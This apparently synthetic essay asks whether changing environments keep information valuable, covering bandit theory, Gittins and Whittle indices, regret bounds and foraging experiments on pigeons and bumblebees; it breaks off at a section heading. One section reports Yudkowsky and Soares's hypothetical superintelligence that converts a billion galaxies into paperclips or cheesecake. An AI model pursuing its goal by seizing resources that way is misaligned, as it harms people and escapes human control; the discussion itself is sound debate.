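# Whether changing environments and rival agents keep information valuable forever

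## The question, and why exploration dies out in an unchanging world

The *value of information* is how much better an agent expects to do by learning something before it acts than by acting without it. The idea comes from decision theory and applies equally to a shopkeeper setting a price, an animal looking for food, or a program choosing advertisements. Statisticians have mostly studied it through the *bandit problem*, named after the slot machine, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and usually sees only the payoff of the option it picked. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) traces the problem to a 1933 article by the Yale biostatistician Thompson, who wanted to use the data from an experiment to guide it while it was still running. An agent *explores* when it chooses an action partly for what the action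 will reveal, giving up some immediate reward, and *exploits* when it chooses the action that looks best given what it already knows.

In an unchanging world, an agent can learn what it needs and then stop exploring. If the world keeps changing, or contains opponents and other learners, information may always be worth acquiring. We need to consider the unchanging world first because the best-known argument that a perfectly rational agent would end up repeating itself forever depends on the world staying the same.

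### What information is worth

Suppose an agent must choose between a safe option that yields 0.8 and a risky one that yields either 1 or 0 with equal chance. The risky option's expected payoff is 0.5, so an agent that knows only these odds takes the safe one. If the agent can learn what the risky option yields before choosing, it takes that option when it yields 1, which happens half the time, and the safe option otherwise. Its average payoff rises to 0.9, so the knowledge is worth 0.1 per choice, and the agent should be willing to give up as much as that to get it. If the safe option yielded 1, the same knowledge would be worth nothing, because it could never give the agent a reason to switch.

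Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a general definition. Let V(p) be the best expected payoff for an agent with beliefs p. The value of a source of information is the average of V over the beliefs the agent might hold after consulting it, minus V at the agent's present beliefs. In the example, p is the probability that the risky option pays 1, and V(p) is the larger of 0.8 and p. The average of V(1) = 1 and V(0) = 0.8 is 0.9, and V(0.5) is 0.8, so the information is worth 0.1. Each action's expected payoff is a straight line in p, and V follows the top of those lines, so it can bend upwards but never downwards. The average of V over two beliefs is therefore never below V at the belief halfway between them, and the value of information is never negative.

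Two classic results state this more fully. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, compared experiments, meaning procedures that yield an observation whose probabilities may depend on the true state of the world. He used a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman: one experiment is more informative than another if, for every set of possible actions, an agent using it can attain every pattern of expected losses attainable with the other. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when, for every set of actions and every weighting of the possible states, the smallest attainable weighted loss is no larger with the first experiment than with the second. Hence, as *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* spells out, an agent that minimises expected loss does at least as well with the more informative experiment in any decision problem. Having no experiment is equivalent to having one whose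 outcome is unrelated to the state of the world, and every other experiment is at least as informative as that.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Intuitively, an agent that has looked can still do whatever it would have done without looking. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds the argument foreshadowed in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in a 1931 article by Hosiasson. Good assumed that the agent maximises expected utility and revises its beliefs by the standard rule of probability, that the observation is free, and that observing does not affect the events that decide whether an action succeeds. Under these assumptions, the theorem holds for a lone agent with exact probabilities. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that it does not carry over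 to agents with imprecise probabilities, who can say only that a chance lies somewhere in a range.

Under Good's theorem, an agent has no reason to refuse free information, because its value is never negative. But the value can be zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any useful information remains. Once the agent in the example knows which kind of risky option it has, a second free look is worth nothing, and so is every look after that.

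### Paying to look

In a bandit problem, gathering information usually means giving up some expected reward. The agent learns about the risky option only by taking it, which means giving up the safe 0.8 for an expected 0.5. If the risky option never changes from one kind to another, a single trial loses 0.3 in expectation and reveals which kind it is. The agent then gains an average of 0.1 per choice over always taking the safe option, so the trial is worthwhile if more than three choices remain after it.

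An agent often also discounts future rewards, multiplying each one by a factor below 1 for every period it has to wait, either because it is impatient or because the process might end. The trial is then worth making when the discount factor is above 0.75.

Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, work through a similar problem, the economist Martin Weitzman's Pandora's box, which shows how a rational search ends. An agent faces several boxes, pays to open each one, and finally keeps the contents of a single open box. In their example, an open box already holds 10. Box 1 holds 14 or nothing with equal chance, and box 2 holds 18 with probability one fifth and otherwise nothing. Opening either costs 1. Weitzman's solution gives each closed box a number, the value already in hand at which opening the box would just break even. Box 1's number is 12, because a half chance of improving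 from 12 to 14 is worth exactly the fee. Box 2's number is 13. The optimal rule is to open the closed box with the highest number, and to stop once the best open box is worth more than every remaining number. Here the agent opens box 2 first, stops if it finds 18, and otherwise opens box 1. That plan is worth 11.4 on average, compared with 11.3 for starting with box 1 and 10 for not searching.

If the open box held 13.5 instead, the agent would never open the other two, even though box 2 might contain 18. Even if it did start searching, an unlimited supply of boxes like box 2 would not keep it searching forever. It would open them until one held 18, which would take five tries on average, and then stop. An unlimited supply of unopened boxes is therefore not enough to make exploration endless if the agent knows roughly what they contain and can keep the best thing it has found.

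"Information stays valuable forever" could mean two different things, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them. In the weak sense, it means there is never a last time when some information is worth acquiring. In the strong sense, it means the average value of new information per period stays above some positive floor. An agent that runs one worthwhile experiment in the first year, another in the tenth, another in the hundredth and so on without end satisfies the weak sense but not the strong one, because its experiments become so rare that their average value per year shrinks to zero.

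### Stopping for good, sometimes on the wrong option

Most bandit problems take too much computation to solve exactly. The main exception is when the future is infinite and discounted. In the 1970s, the statistician John Gittins found that the best plan in this case is to compute a number for each option from that option's record alone, and take the option with the highest number. This number, now called the Gittins index, is the guaranteed payoff per period that would leave the agent indifferent between taking the guarantee and trying the uncertain option with the guarantee to fall back on. Weitzman's break-even value for a box is an example of a Gittins index.

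The index of the risky option above can be calculated from the guarantee g and the discount factor d. If the agent tries the option, half the time it collects 1 forever, and half the time it gets 0 once and then returns to g. Trying the option is worth the same as taking the guarantee when g = 1/2 + dg/2, which gives g = 1/(2 − d). With a discount factor of 0.9, the index is about 0.91, well above the expected immediate payoff of 0.5. Gittins and Wang (1992), in *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices*, named the difference, here 0.41, the learning component. It is the bonus an option gets for uncertainty that trying it can resolve. After one trial the option's payoff is known, so the bonus is zero.

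Real trials are noisier, and noise can lead an agent to settle on the worse option. Suppose a new option succeeds either 90% of the time or 10% of the time, and the agent thinks the two equally likely. The alternative always yields 0.6, a success is worth 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The new option is worth a try. If the try fails, the chance that the option is the good kind drops from 50% to 10%, and the expected reward from a second try is 0.18, which is 0.42 less than the safe 0.6. Even if a second try revealed the truth completely, it would offer only a one-in-ten chance of gaining 0.3 in every later period, which is worth 0.27 after discounting. Since this is less than 0.42, the agent goes back to the safe option. The safe option teaches it nothing about the new one, so its beliefs don't change and it never tries the new option again. A good option fails its first trial one time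 in ten, and an agent that has reasoned correctly then settles for two thirds of the average reward it could have had.

The agent in this position knows that it may be wrong. The truth would still be worth something to it, but the only way to find out requires giving up more than the truth is worth.

According to *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), the economist Michael Rothschild asked in 1974 whether a seller who follows an optimal pricing policy is certain to eventually learn what demand is really like. He showed that in general the answer is no when the seller chooses from a finite list of prices. McLennan found in 1984 that the seller can also fail to learn when free to charge any price in a range.

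An example from Harrison and colleagues shows how a seller can stop learning. Two demand curves are possible. At price p the chance of a sale is 1.4 − 0.9p on one and 0.8 − 0.3p on the other. At a price of 1, the chance is one half on both curves, so sales at that price don't reveal which curve is true. A seller who thinks the second curve is twice as likely as the first, and who maximises expected profit on the next sale, will charge exactly 1. Its beliefs never change, so it charges 1 forever. The best price would be about 0.78 on the first curve and 1.33 on the second, so the seller forgoes 6 to 8% of its possible revenue. A planner who looks ahead will often give up some immediate profit to charge an informative price. But McLennan showed that even the optimal planner, if it discounts the future, can with positive probability end up charging an uninformative price forever.

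For bandits with independent options, Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit II*, report as well known that any discounting leaves some chance of settling, optimally, on an inferior option. Fryer and Harms (2015), in *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information*, prove a matching result for a model with one safe and one risky option. The agent learns the truth in the long run only if it spends an infinite amount of time on the risky option. A more patient agent makes the error less often because it accepts a longer run of failures before giving up. A long enough run still makes it give up, and when one option is fully known, it never returns to the other. *The Sequential Design of Bernoulli Experiments Including Switching Costs* establishes the same stopping rule for a fixed number of trials without discounting. Once it is optimal to choose the known option, it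 is optimal to stay with it to the end. In all of these settings, an agent can reach a point after which exploring is never again worthwhile, so information lacks perpetual value even in the weak sense.

### Exploring forever, and hardly at all

Discounting is a choice to give later rewards less weight, and a question about "forever" is perhaps better studied with an agent that gives them full weight. Jacko distinguishes a school of bandit theory, going back to Herbert Robbins, that does this and prioritizes finding the better option over limiting the reward lost while searching. Its usual measure is *regret*, the reward an agent loses relative to a benchmark, here the reward from always playing the best option.

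Tze Leung Lai and Robbins proved the central result in 1985. It concerns policies that do well whatever the true success rates happen to be, which excludes a policy of stubbornly playing one option and getting lucky. Under any such policy, as *Infomax strategies for an optimal balance between exploration and exploitation* (2016) sets out, the expected number of times the agent plays an inferior option over T rounds must grow at least as fast as

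ln T / D,

where ln is the natural logarithm and D measures how hard the inferior option is to tell apart from the best one. For options that either win or lose, with success rates q for the inferior option and p for the best, D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). Some policies attain the bound, so it describes what good exploration looks like as well as what it cannot avoid.

The logarithm arises because the agent can never be sure that an option with a poor record has not simply been unlucky. After n trials, the chance that an option as good as the best would look as bad as this one falls roughly as e^(−nD). Wrongly dismissing the option would lower the agent's rewards in all of the remaining rounds, up to T of them, so the agent wants the chance of that mistake to be about 1 in T. Setting e^(−nD) equal to 1/T gives n = ln T / D. A longer future justifies a few more trials because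 a mistake would do more harm.

With success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, D is about 0.0204, and the formula gives about 680 plays of the worse option in a million rounds and about 1,015 in a billion. The bound is exact only in the limit, so these figures are a guide to the rate of growth, not a forecast. By these figures, the agent returns to the worse option fewer than 340 times in the 999 million rounds after the first million. Each play of the worse option loses 0.1 wins on average, so the agent loses about 100 wins over the whole billion rounds, or one ten-millionth of a win per round. When the success rates are closer, the agent has to check more often. For rates of 0.60 and 0.59, the formula gives about 66,000 plays of the worse option in the first million rounds, though each loses only a tenth as much and the number of plays still grows logarithmically.

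So the undiscounted agent never finishes exploring, because ln T has no upper limit. This satisfies the weak sense of perpetual value but not the strong sense, since ln T divided by T goes to zero. In an unchanging world with a fixed set of options, whether an agent ever stops experimenting depends on its patience, but its rate of experimentation falls to zero however patient it is.

### The argument from boredom

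Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based a claim about the far future on this pattern. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), he lists boredom, along with sympathy and consciousness, among the human qualities without which the future would lose most of its value. He uses "boredom" to mean a preference for a steady trickle of new things that teach one something. He warns against inferring that because every rational agent must balance exploring against exploiting, every rational agent will sometimes tire of exploiting, and so something like human boredom will appear in any intelligent mind. He calls this "universalizing anthropomorphic values". He argues that evolution may have given people boredom to make them explore, but that people now want novelty for its own sake, and an efficient agent without that desire would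 have no reason to acquire it.

He imagines a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. At first it thinks a lot about better ways to harvest matter and make clips. As the returns on thinking diminish, it thinks less and produces more, always using the best method it has found so far, since its goals give it no reason to avoid repetition.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the point in 2025 in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence could calculate the value of information without having any drive to find things out. Their new example is a superintelligence that wants tasty cheesecake and controls a billion galaxies. It can't work out the ideal recipe in advance, so it has to experiment. It spends a million years and one galaxy trying every plausible cheesecake,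 never repeating one, until the expected gain from further trials is infinitesimal. Then it converts all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found and eats only that kind until the end of time. In response to the worry that such a mind would stagnate, they add that it also uses the research galaxy to try any technology that might conceivably help.

Yudkowsky and Soares say this is optimal if the agent values the number of cheesecakes weighted by their tastiness, if tastiness is hard to derive from theory but stable once learned, and if the agent's preferences contain no penalty for repetition. Under these conditions, bandit theory largely supports them. We would expect an agent with a discounted or finite future to switch cleanly from exploring to exploiting. An agent that gave full weight to an infinite future would keep retrying rejected recipes occasionally, at a rate that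 soon became negligible. The galaxy in their story is illustrative and doesn't come from a theorem, but they are right that the share spent on research should shrink toward zero. Their eater settles on the tastiest cheesecake it has found, which may not be the tastiest there is, and this too is consistent with Rothschild.

Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments under *In Praise of Boredom* that boredom is a universal instrumental value, meaning that it is useful for almost any goal. An agent searching a mostly unexplored space does badly if it keeps sampling the same spot, so an efficient searcher will move on from what it has already tried, which is how boredom shows in behavior. The paperclip machine stops exploring because it has run out of new methods to try, which Tyler considered a peculiarity of the example, not a general property of efficient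 agents. A gold-mining machine, he wrote, would never tire of digging holes but would tire of unprofitable research. In a later discussion of Yudkowsky's paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, he added that exploration could last a very long time in any case, since learning how to expand through a galaxy, for instance, takes galaxy-scale experiments.

Yudkowsky replied that the balance between exploring and exploiting does have a solution on which ideal agents converge, and that it yields nothing like human boredom. In a 2011 interview he said that this solution leads to what people would regard as "a boring, worthless, valueless future". Tyler complained that Yudkowsky asserted this with hardly any argument. Another participant asked whether Tyler was confusing the experience of boredom with a pattern of behaviour. Tyler answered that the experience was a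 side issue, and that he cared about whether creatures with purely instrumental boredom would create a worthless future.

The two agree more than their tone suggests. Neither denies that an efficient agent explores while there is something worth finding, and neither thinks it would explore for its own sake unless its goals included that. They disagree about how long there will be something worth finding. Tyler points to the scale of the experiments. Slow, resource-intensive experiments would prolong exploration, possibly for millions of years, but if the facts don't change, the agent needs to find each answer only once. An agent with a long enough future would still spend nearly all of it using answers it already has. For exploration to continue at a steady rate, Tyler would need new valuable unknowns to keep appearing.

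Yudkowsky's argument requires the supply of valuable information to run out, and it does so because he assumes, like every model above, that the environment doesn't change. The seller's demand curve is fixed before the first customer arrives. The success rates in Lai and Robbins are the same in round one billion as in round one. The best cheesecake stays the best once found, because its tastiness is "stable once learned" and nobody else in the universe is doing anything that could affect it. If the environment does change, an old observation loses some of its value each period, and an option rejected long ago on good evidence may now be the better one.

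## When to recheck an option that changes

An agent that has given up on an option in a changing world must decide when, if ever, to try it again. In *Interval Timing and Optimal Foraging*, Bateson (2003) describes a simple case that the behavioural ecologist David Stephens analysed in 1987, in which an animal can feed in either of two patches. One patch always yields the same amount of food, while the other has a constant chance of switching between a good state that yields more than the steady patch and a bad state that yields less. The animal can learn the changing patch's current state only by feeding there, but one visit is enough. Its goal is to get as much food as possible per unit of time over the long run.

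Stephens found that the animal should revisit the fluctuating patch at regular intervals. The best interval depends on how much food the animal gives up by sampling the patch while it is bad and how much it misses by staying away while the patch is good.

### How long to wait

In this version of the earlier example, the risky option now switches between good and bad with probability q each period, where q is at most one half. It pays 1 when good and 0 when bad, while the safe option still pays s = 0.8 per period. The agent takes the risky option until it pays 0, then takes the safe option for n periods before checking the risky one again.

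To find the best n, we need the chance that the option has recovered by the time of the check. If the chance that it is good is x in one period, then in the next it is x(1 − q) + (1 − x)q. This moves x towards one half, and the remaining gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2q each period. Right after a 0, the agent knows the option is bad, so the gap is one half. The check comes n + 1 periods later, when the chance of finding the option good is

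p = (1 − (1 − 2q)^(n+1)) / 2.

Now follow the agent from one 0 to the next. It collects s for n periods and then checks. With probability p it finds the option good and enjoys an average of 1/q good periods. Either way the cycle ends with a single period that pays nothing, which is either the failed check itself or the period in which a good spell turns out to be over. A cycle therefore lasts n + 1 + p/q periods on average and yields ns + p/q, so the agent's long-run average reward is

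(ns + p/q) / (n + 1 + p/q).

This exceeds s only when p(1 − s)/q is greater than s. The left side is the chance of success times the extra reward from a whole good spell, and the right side is the cost of the one empty period that every check eventually brings. However long the agent waits, p never rises above one half. So rechecking can pay only if

q < (1 − s) / (2s).

Putting s = 0.8 into the formula gives a limit of 0.125, or one switch every eight periods on average.

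| Chance of a switch per period (q) | Best wait before rechecking | Average reward | Gain over never rechecking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90 periods | 0.891 | 0.091 |
| 0.01 | 29 periods | 0.871 | 0.071 |
| 0.05 | 14 periods | 0.834 | 0.034 |
| 0.07 | 13 periods | 0.822 | 0.022 |
| 0.10 | 14 periods | 0.808 | 0.008 |
| 0.12 | 18 periods | 0.801 | 0.001 |
| 0.125 or more | never rechecks | 0.800 | 0 |

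For any q between zero and 0.125, the agent keeps rechecking forever and its average gain per period doesn't shrink, so information has perpetual value in the strong sense. An agent that looks only once, which was enough when the option never changed, will eventually be either using a bad option or ignoring a good one.

### Why the checks speed up and then stop

Faster change affects the decision in two opposite ways. The first is that observations go out of date sooner, which favours checking more often. After the agent sees a 0, the gap between 50% and its estimated chance of a 1 halves in about 34 periods when q is 0.01, in under 7 when q is 0.05 and in about 3 when q is 0.10.

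But faster change also shortens the good spells. At q = 0.01, a good spell lasts 100 periods on average and yields 20 more than the steady option over the same time. Since a check costs 0.8, the agent breaks even with a 4% chance of success. At q = 0.05, the gain falls to 4 and the agent needs a 20% chance. It needs 40% at q = 0.10 and 50% at q = 0.125, but the chance of success can only approach 50%, never reach it.

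When change is slow, the first effect dominates. The best interval between the last 0 and the next check is roughly the square root of 2s/((1 − s)q), so change that is four times as fast halves the interval. By q = 0.07 the shrinking prize offsets the first effect, and beyond about 0.08 the interval lengthens again, growing without limit as q approaches 0.125. The agent therefore waits the shortest time before checking at an intermediate rate of change, although its gain from checking keeps falling as q rises.

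Information about the option still has value beyond the 0.125 threshold. A free look at the option's current state before each choice would be worth 0.1 per period, as in the earlier example, however fast the option changed. But the agent in the model has to use a turn to look, and it can act on what it finds only from the next turn on. Beyond the threshold, what it learns goes out of date too quickly to make up for the lost turn. Other models in which fast change stops learning rely on related reasoning.

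The change also has to be unpredictable. If the option switched every period, the agent could work out its state in all later periods from one observation. It could then alternate between the two options and earn 0.9 without learning anything further. Bateson describes a milder case from nature, a field study in which the biologist Frank Gill refilled an artificial nectar feeder 10 or 15 minutes after a hummingbird had emptied it. Birds that had a feeder almost to themselves came to wait a little longer than the refill time before returning. Such a bird needs a good sense of time, but once it knows the schedule, it learns very little from a visit.

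The hummingbird's feeder changes because the bird has drunk from it, whereas Stephens's fluctuating patch changes regardless of what the forager does. Guo and Hermundstad (2025), in *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal*, analyse several kinds of options that empty when the agent collects from them and refill after a delay. In one kind, every visit restarts the delay, even if the agent finds nothing. Their example is a beehive, where each raid for honey scares off the bees that make it. An agent that checks such an option too often can collect less than one that checks rarely. The recheck model leaves out the damage that checking can do to the option.

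### Impatience

So far the agent has cared only about its long-run average reward. An agent that discounts the future gives up reward now to check and collects most of the reward from a good spell later, so it needs better prospects to justify a check than an agent that doesn't discount.

Let d be the discount factor and let X be the advantage, compared with staying on the steady option, of arriving to find the fluctuating option good. The agent gains 1 − s at once. In the next period the option is still good with probability 1 − q, and otherwise the agent loses s and leaves. So X = (1 − s) + d((1 − q)X − qs). At the best odds a long wait can offer, which approach one half, a check is worthwhile only if X is greater than s. Solving for q gives the condition

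q < (1 − s(2 − d)) / (2sd).

When d is 1, this equals the earlier threshold. With s = 0.8, a discount factor of 0.9 lowers the threshold from 0.125 to about 0.083, and a factor of 0.8 lowers it to about 0.031. At 0.75 the threshold reaches zero, so the agent never rechecks, however slowly the option changes. In the unchanging world, a single trial of the risky option also stopped being worthwhile at a discount factor of 0.75.

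Impatience also makes the agent wait much longer when change is slow. At q = 0.001, the patient agent rechecks after 90 periods. A good spell then lasts 1,000 periods on average, but an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 gets little benefit from the later part of it. That agent therefore needs a much better chance of success before it rechecks, and it waits more than 400 periods.

The steady option must be worth at least 1/(2 − d + 2dq) before the agent stops rechecking. Without change, q is zero and this threshold becomes 1/(2 − d), the Gittins index of the risky option. With change, it is an instance of Whittle's index, which Peter Whittle devised for *restless* bandits, whose options can change even while the agent is not using them. In *Indexability of Restless Bandit Problems and Optimality of Whittle's Index*, Liu and Zhao (2008) derived exact formulas for this index in a class of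 restless problems that includes choosing among communication channels. Their formulas cover both agents that discount future rewards and agents that maximise their long-run average reward.

For an animal, having a meal interrupted is a more realistic threat than impatience. *Interruptions to foraging and learning in a changing environment* (1999) models a forager that chooses between a constant reward and a noisy one whose average drifts, while predators, bad weather or competitors may interrupt it at any moment. When interruptions are unlikely, the forager should use the uncertain option extensively. As they become more likely, the best strategy switches abruptly to using only the known option. Interruptions make it harder to gather information and keep it current, and they also increase how much information the forager needs before the uncertain option is worth choosing. As in the recheck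 model, there is therefore a point at which sampling stops altogether.

### Pigeons

Stephens and three colleagues tested his model on pigeons in *Tracking a fluctuating environment* (Shettleworth, Krebs and colleagues, 1988). They put the birds in a box with a feeder and a pecking key at each end. Pecks at the stable end earned food with a fixed probability throughout a treatment. The fluctuating end switched, with a probability of 0.002 per trial, between a bad state that gave no food and a good state in which food was at least as likely as at the stable end. Coloured lights showed the state of the fluctuating end as soon as the bird pecked there, so the bird could learn the current state from one peck, as the model requires. After each reward the pigeon had to return to the middle of the box before it could choose again. The experimenters varied the chances of reward at the stable end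 and in the good state between treatments.

The birds broadly behaved as the model predicts. While the fluctuating end was bad, they mostly fed at the stable end and only occasionally tried the other. When they found the fluctuating end good, they generally stayed until it turned bad. They also sampled it more often when the stable end yielded less. In the worked example, lowering the steady payoff from 0.8 to 0.5 at q = 0.01 cuts the best wait from 29 periods to 13, because a failed check then loses less and a successful one gains more. Shettleworth and colleagues found that the pigeons' total payoff came close to the maximum.

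The details fit the model less well, and Bateson lists three discrepancies. First, the pigeons sampled at random intervals, but the model predicts regular ones. Second, how often they sampled did not depend on how rewarding the good state was, and they kept sampling even when it was no better than the stable end. In that case s equals 1 on the model's scale and the threshold for q is zero, so no check could have increased their food intake. Third, the birds sometimes left the fluctuating end while it was good to visit the stable one, which lost them food and gave them no useful information.

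Checking at random times instead of regular intervals lowers the payoff only slightly. In the example with s = 0.8 and q = 0.01, an agent that checks with the same small probability every period, so that a check comes 25 periods after the last 0 on average, earns 0.862 per period. Perfectly regular checks earn 0.871. A bird with a crude rule can therefore do nearly as well as one with the best rule. This helps to explain the birds' high payoffs, but it also makes those payoffs weak evidence that the birds were following the model.

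Shettleworth and colleagues proposed a different mechanism, based on a theory of how animals judge time. They suggested that the pigeon remembers a spread of past delays before food at each end. To choose, it draws one remembered delay at random for each end and goes where the delay is shorter. Sometimes that is the worse end. This accounts for the random timing, the pointless sampling and the visits to the stable end. It should also produce more sampling when the stable end gives food less often, because the remembered delays there would be longer. The birds' agreement with Stephens's model on this point therefore doesn't show that they were weighing the value of information. Some of their apparent exploration may have come from imprecise memory.

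### Jays and bumblebees

Memory also matters because an animal has to decide how much weight to give old observations. In the recheck model, the latest visit gives the agent all the information it needs, but real visits are often ambiguous, so an animal must combine several. Bateson points out that it makes sense to give recent experience more weight where conditions change quickly. In *Tracking a changing environment*, Dunlap and Stephens (2012) explored this link in blue jays, studying memory and the effects of a night's break alongside sampling.

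*Sampling and tracking a changing environment* (Dunlap, Papaj and Dornhaus, 2017) tested the effect of the rate of change more directly, in bumblebees. The bees chose repeatedly between a steady, mediocre reward and one that fluctuated between low and high. The experiment varied how long the fluctuating reward stayed at one level, and it varied the sizes of the rewards to change how much the bees lost by choosing wrongly. The bees sampled the fluctuating option more often when it changed more often, as the model predicts for slower rates of change. But they were surprisingly poor at using what they learned, and reliably chose the better option only when the fluctuating reward stayed at one level for a long time and the potential gains were high.

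The slides of a talk called *Tracking a Changing Environment* appear to describe the same experiment. They describe 96 bees from eight colonies, each making 80 choices, with four levels of persistence and three reward settings. Both factors clearly affected sampling (P < 0.00001 for persistence and P = 0.0072 for rewards), and there was no sign that the effect of one depended on the other. The conclusion in the slides is that bees learn the overall rate of change and adjust their sampling to it, but don't always use the new information to track the better option. In the recheck model, an agent samples only to act on the result, so a bee that samples and then ignores the result violates the model's central assumption.

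The slides also report a model's prediction that sampling works best at "middle rates of change". The waits in the table follow the same curve, longest at the two extremes and shortest in between. The rise in sampling that Dunlap, Papaj and Dornhaus found supports one side of that curve, but it doesn't distinguish the recheck model from a simpler rule that bees sample more whenever rewards vary more. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to speed up the change until checking was no longer worthwhile and see whether the bees stopped checking.

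A related experiment gives some reason to take the simpler rule seriously. In *Temporal reward variability promotes sampling of a new flower type by bumblebees*, bees fed from artificial flowers of three colours, whose rewards fluctuated for some bees and followed a stable schedule for others. A fourth type of flower never held any reward, but the bees that had experienced fluctuating rewards visited it more than the others did. This could be a sensible habit in nature, where a poor flower may improve later.

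Results this mixed are normal for the field. Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, reviewed tests of two older and better-studied models, which predict what prey an animal should take and when it should leave a patch that is running out. He and Krebs had tabulated 125 studies and found only 11 clear quantitative fits, though about 64% of the studies had not set out to test exact numbers. The broad trends held up much better. In almost every test, for instance, animals stayed longer in a patch when the next one was further away. Stephens argued that such trends should hold up because many different models of efficient foraging predict them. The tendency to sample more when the environment changes faster may be another such trend. The threshold at which sampling should stop depends much more on the model's exact assumptions, and neither the pigeon nor the bumblebee results show animals stopping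 there.

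## What bandit theory proves about tracking many changing options

The recheck model has one option that changes, one that doesn't, and an agent that knows the rate of change. A news site choosing which article to promote has many options changing at once, and it learns nothing about the others when it promotes one. Whittle introduced restless bandits in 1988 to describe problems like this. In the classic bandit problem that Gittins solved, only the option in use can change state, so an option the agent leaves alone stays as it was. Restless options can also change while they are not in use, and the agent knows only how likely each change is. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (Li, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) lists applications including recommending content to people whose tastes shift and deciding which patients a health programme should phone.

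Finding the best plan for a restless bandit is PSPACE-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. It is so hard because the agent has to allow for everything that may have happened to each option since it last looked. According to *Optimal Policies for Observing Time Series and Related Restless Bandit Problems* (2017), even getting close to the best plan is this hard in general. Whittle's index avoids the difficulty by scoring each option separately. Niño-Mora (2026), in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*, reviews decades of work on such rules and finds that they often perform well in practice.

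Much of the recent theory addresses the easier question of how much reward an agent must lose because the world changes. The usual measure is dynamic regret, the agent's shortfall against someone who always knows which option is currently best. Static regret, which compares the agent with the best single option in hindsight, matters more when an opponent sets the payoffs. An upper bound on regret limits how much a particular policy can lose, while a lower bound is a minimum loss that every policy must suffer in some world.

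### Counting changes and adding up drift

The simplest way to measure change is to count the rounds in which any option's average payoff shifts. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, prove a lower bound for A options and at most N changes over T rounds. Whatever policy the agent follows, there is a world in which its dynamic regret is at least

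(σ/27) √((A − 1)(N + 1)T),

where σ measures how noisy the payoffs are. Dividing by T gives a loss per round proportional to √((A − 1)/n), where n is the average number of rounds between changes. If N stays fixed while T grows, n grows too and the loss per round goes to zero. But if a change comes every n rounds on average forever, the loss per round never shrinks. Huang and colleagues point out that even an agent needing only one trial to readjust would lose something at every change, so its total loss would grow in proportion to T.

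Counting changes treats a tiny change like a huge one, so a payoff that drifts slightly every round counts as T changes. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2019), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-Stationary Rewards*, instead take the largest change in any option's average payoff in each round and add these up over all T rounds. The *variation budget* V caps this total. If one option's average payoff rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 while the others stay fixed, the total is 0.6 whether the rise takes ten rounds or a million. For a given number of options, Besbes and colleagues prove that the smallest dynamic regret a policy can guarantee in every world within the budget is of order V^(1/3) T^(2/3).

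The proof that no policy can do better divides the T rounds into blocks. In each block, one option, picked at random, wins with probability 1/2 + ε, and the others win with probability 1/2. It takes about 1/ε² trials to tell apart two win rates that differ by ε. If the blocks are about that long, the agent is only beginning to work out which option is best when the next block starts and its evidence becomes useless, so it loses about ε per round throughout. There are about Tε² blocks, and each new one uses about ε of the budget V, so V is about Tε³. The loss per round is therefore about (V/T)^(1/3), which over T rounds comes to about V^(1/3) T^(2/3).

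The policy that attains this rate, Rexp3, is crude. It runs Exp3, an algorithm designed for payoffs that an opponent may set, and discards all its past observations at regular intervals. Between restarts it favours options that have paid well since the last one, and with a small fixed probability it picks an option at random. Longer intervals give the agent more observations to average over, but more of them are out of date. With two options and V/T equal to 0.001, the formulas of Besbes and colleagues give a restart every 112 rounds and a random pick in about 8.5% of rounds. If the drift is a thousand times slower, the agent restarts every 11,151 rounds and picks at random in 0.85% of rounds.

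These figures depend on V and T only through the ratio V/T. If the world keeps drifting at the same average rate, V grows in proportion to T. Rexp3 then keeps exploring at the same rate forever, and no policy can bring the worst-case loss per round to zero. If V stays fixed as T grows, the loss per round goes to zero, though more slowly than in an unchanging world. In that case Rexp3 explores in about T^(2/3) rounds, compared with about √T when payoffs are fixed but may be arbitrarily close together.

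Besbes and colleagues also simulated two options whose payoffs rose and fell in opposite directions, using a related policy that gradually gives old observations less weight. With V fixed at 3 and up to 300 million rounds, regret grew roughly as T to the power 0.68, close to the predicted two thirds.

### Large regret with nothing to learn

Dynamic regret that keeps growing in proportion to T does not prove that information stays valuable. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023) give an example in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*. One option wins 80% of the time. The other always wins or always loses until it is reset, when a fair coin toss decides which. Each round has some chance of a reset. When that chance is 100%, the second option is just a fair coin, and the best an agent can do is take the first option every time. Someone who knew each toss in advance would earn 0.1 more per round on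 average, so the best possible agent has a dynamic regret of 0.1 per round forever, although no past observation could help it choose.

The average payoffs are the same as in the recheck model with s = 0.8. A reset sets the option's state by coin toss, so it changes the state only half the time. The patient agent therefore stops rechecking when the chance of a reset exceeds 25%, and its dynamic regret is then exactly 0.1 per round.

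The dynamic regret of the best possible agent is how much it would gain if it were told the best option before each round. As in the recheck model, the agent may be unable to get that information in time through its own actions. To find out whether learning is worthwhile, we need to compare an agent that learns with one that doesn't.

### How unpredictable the best option is

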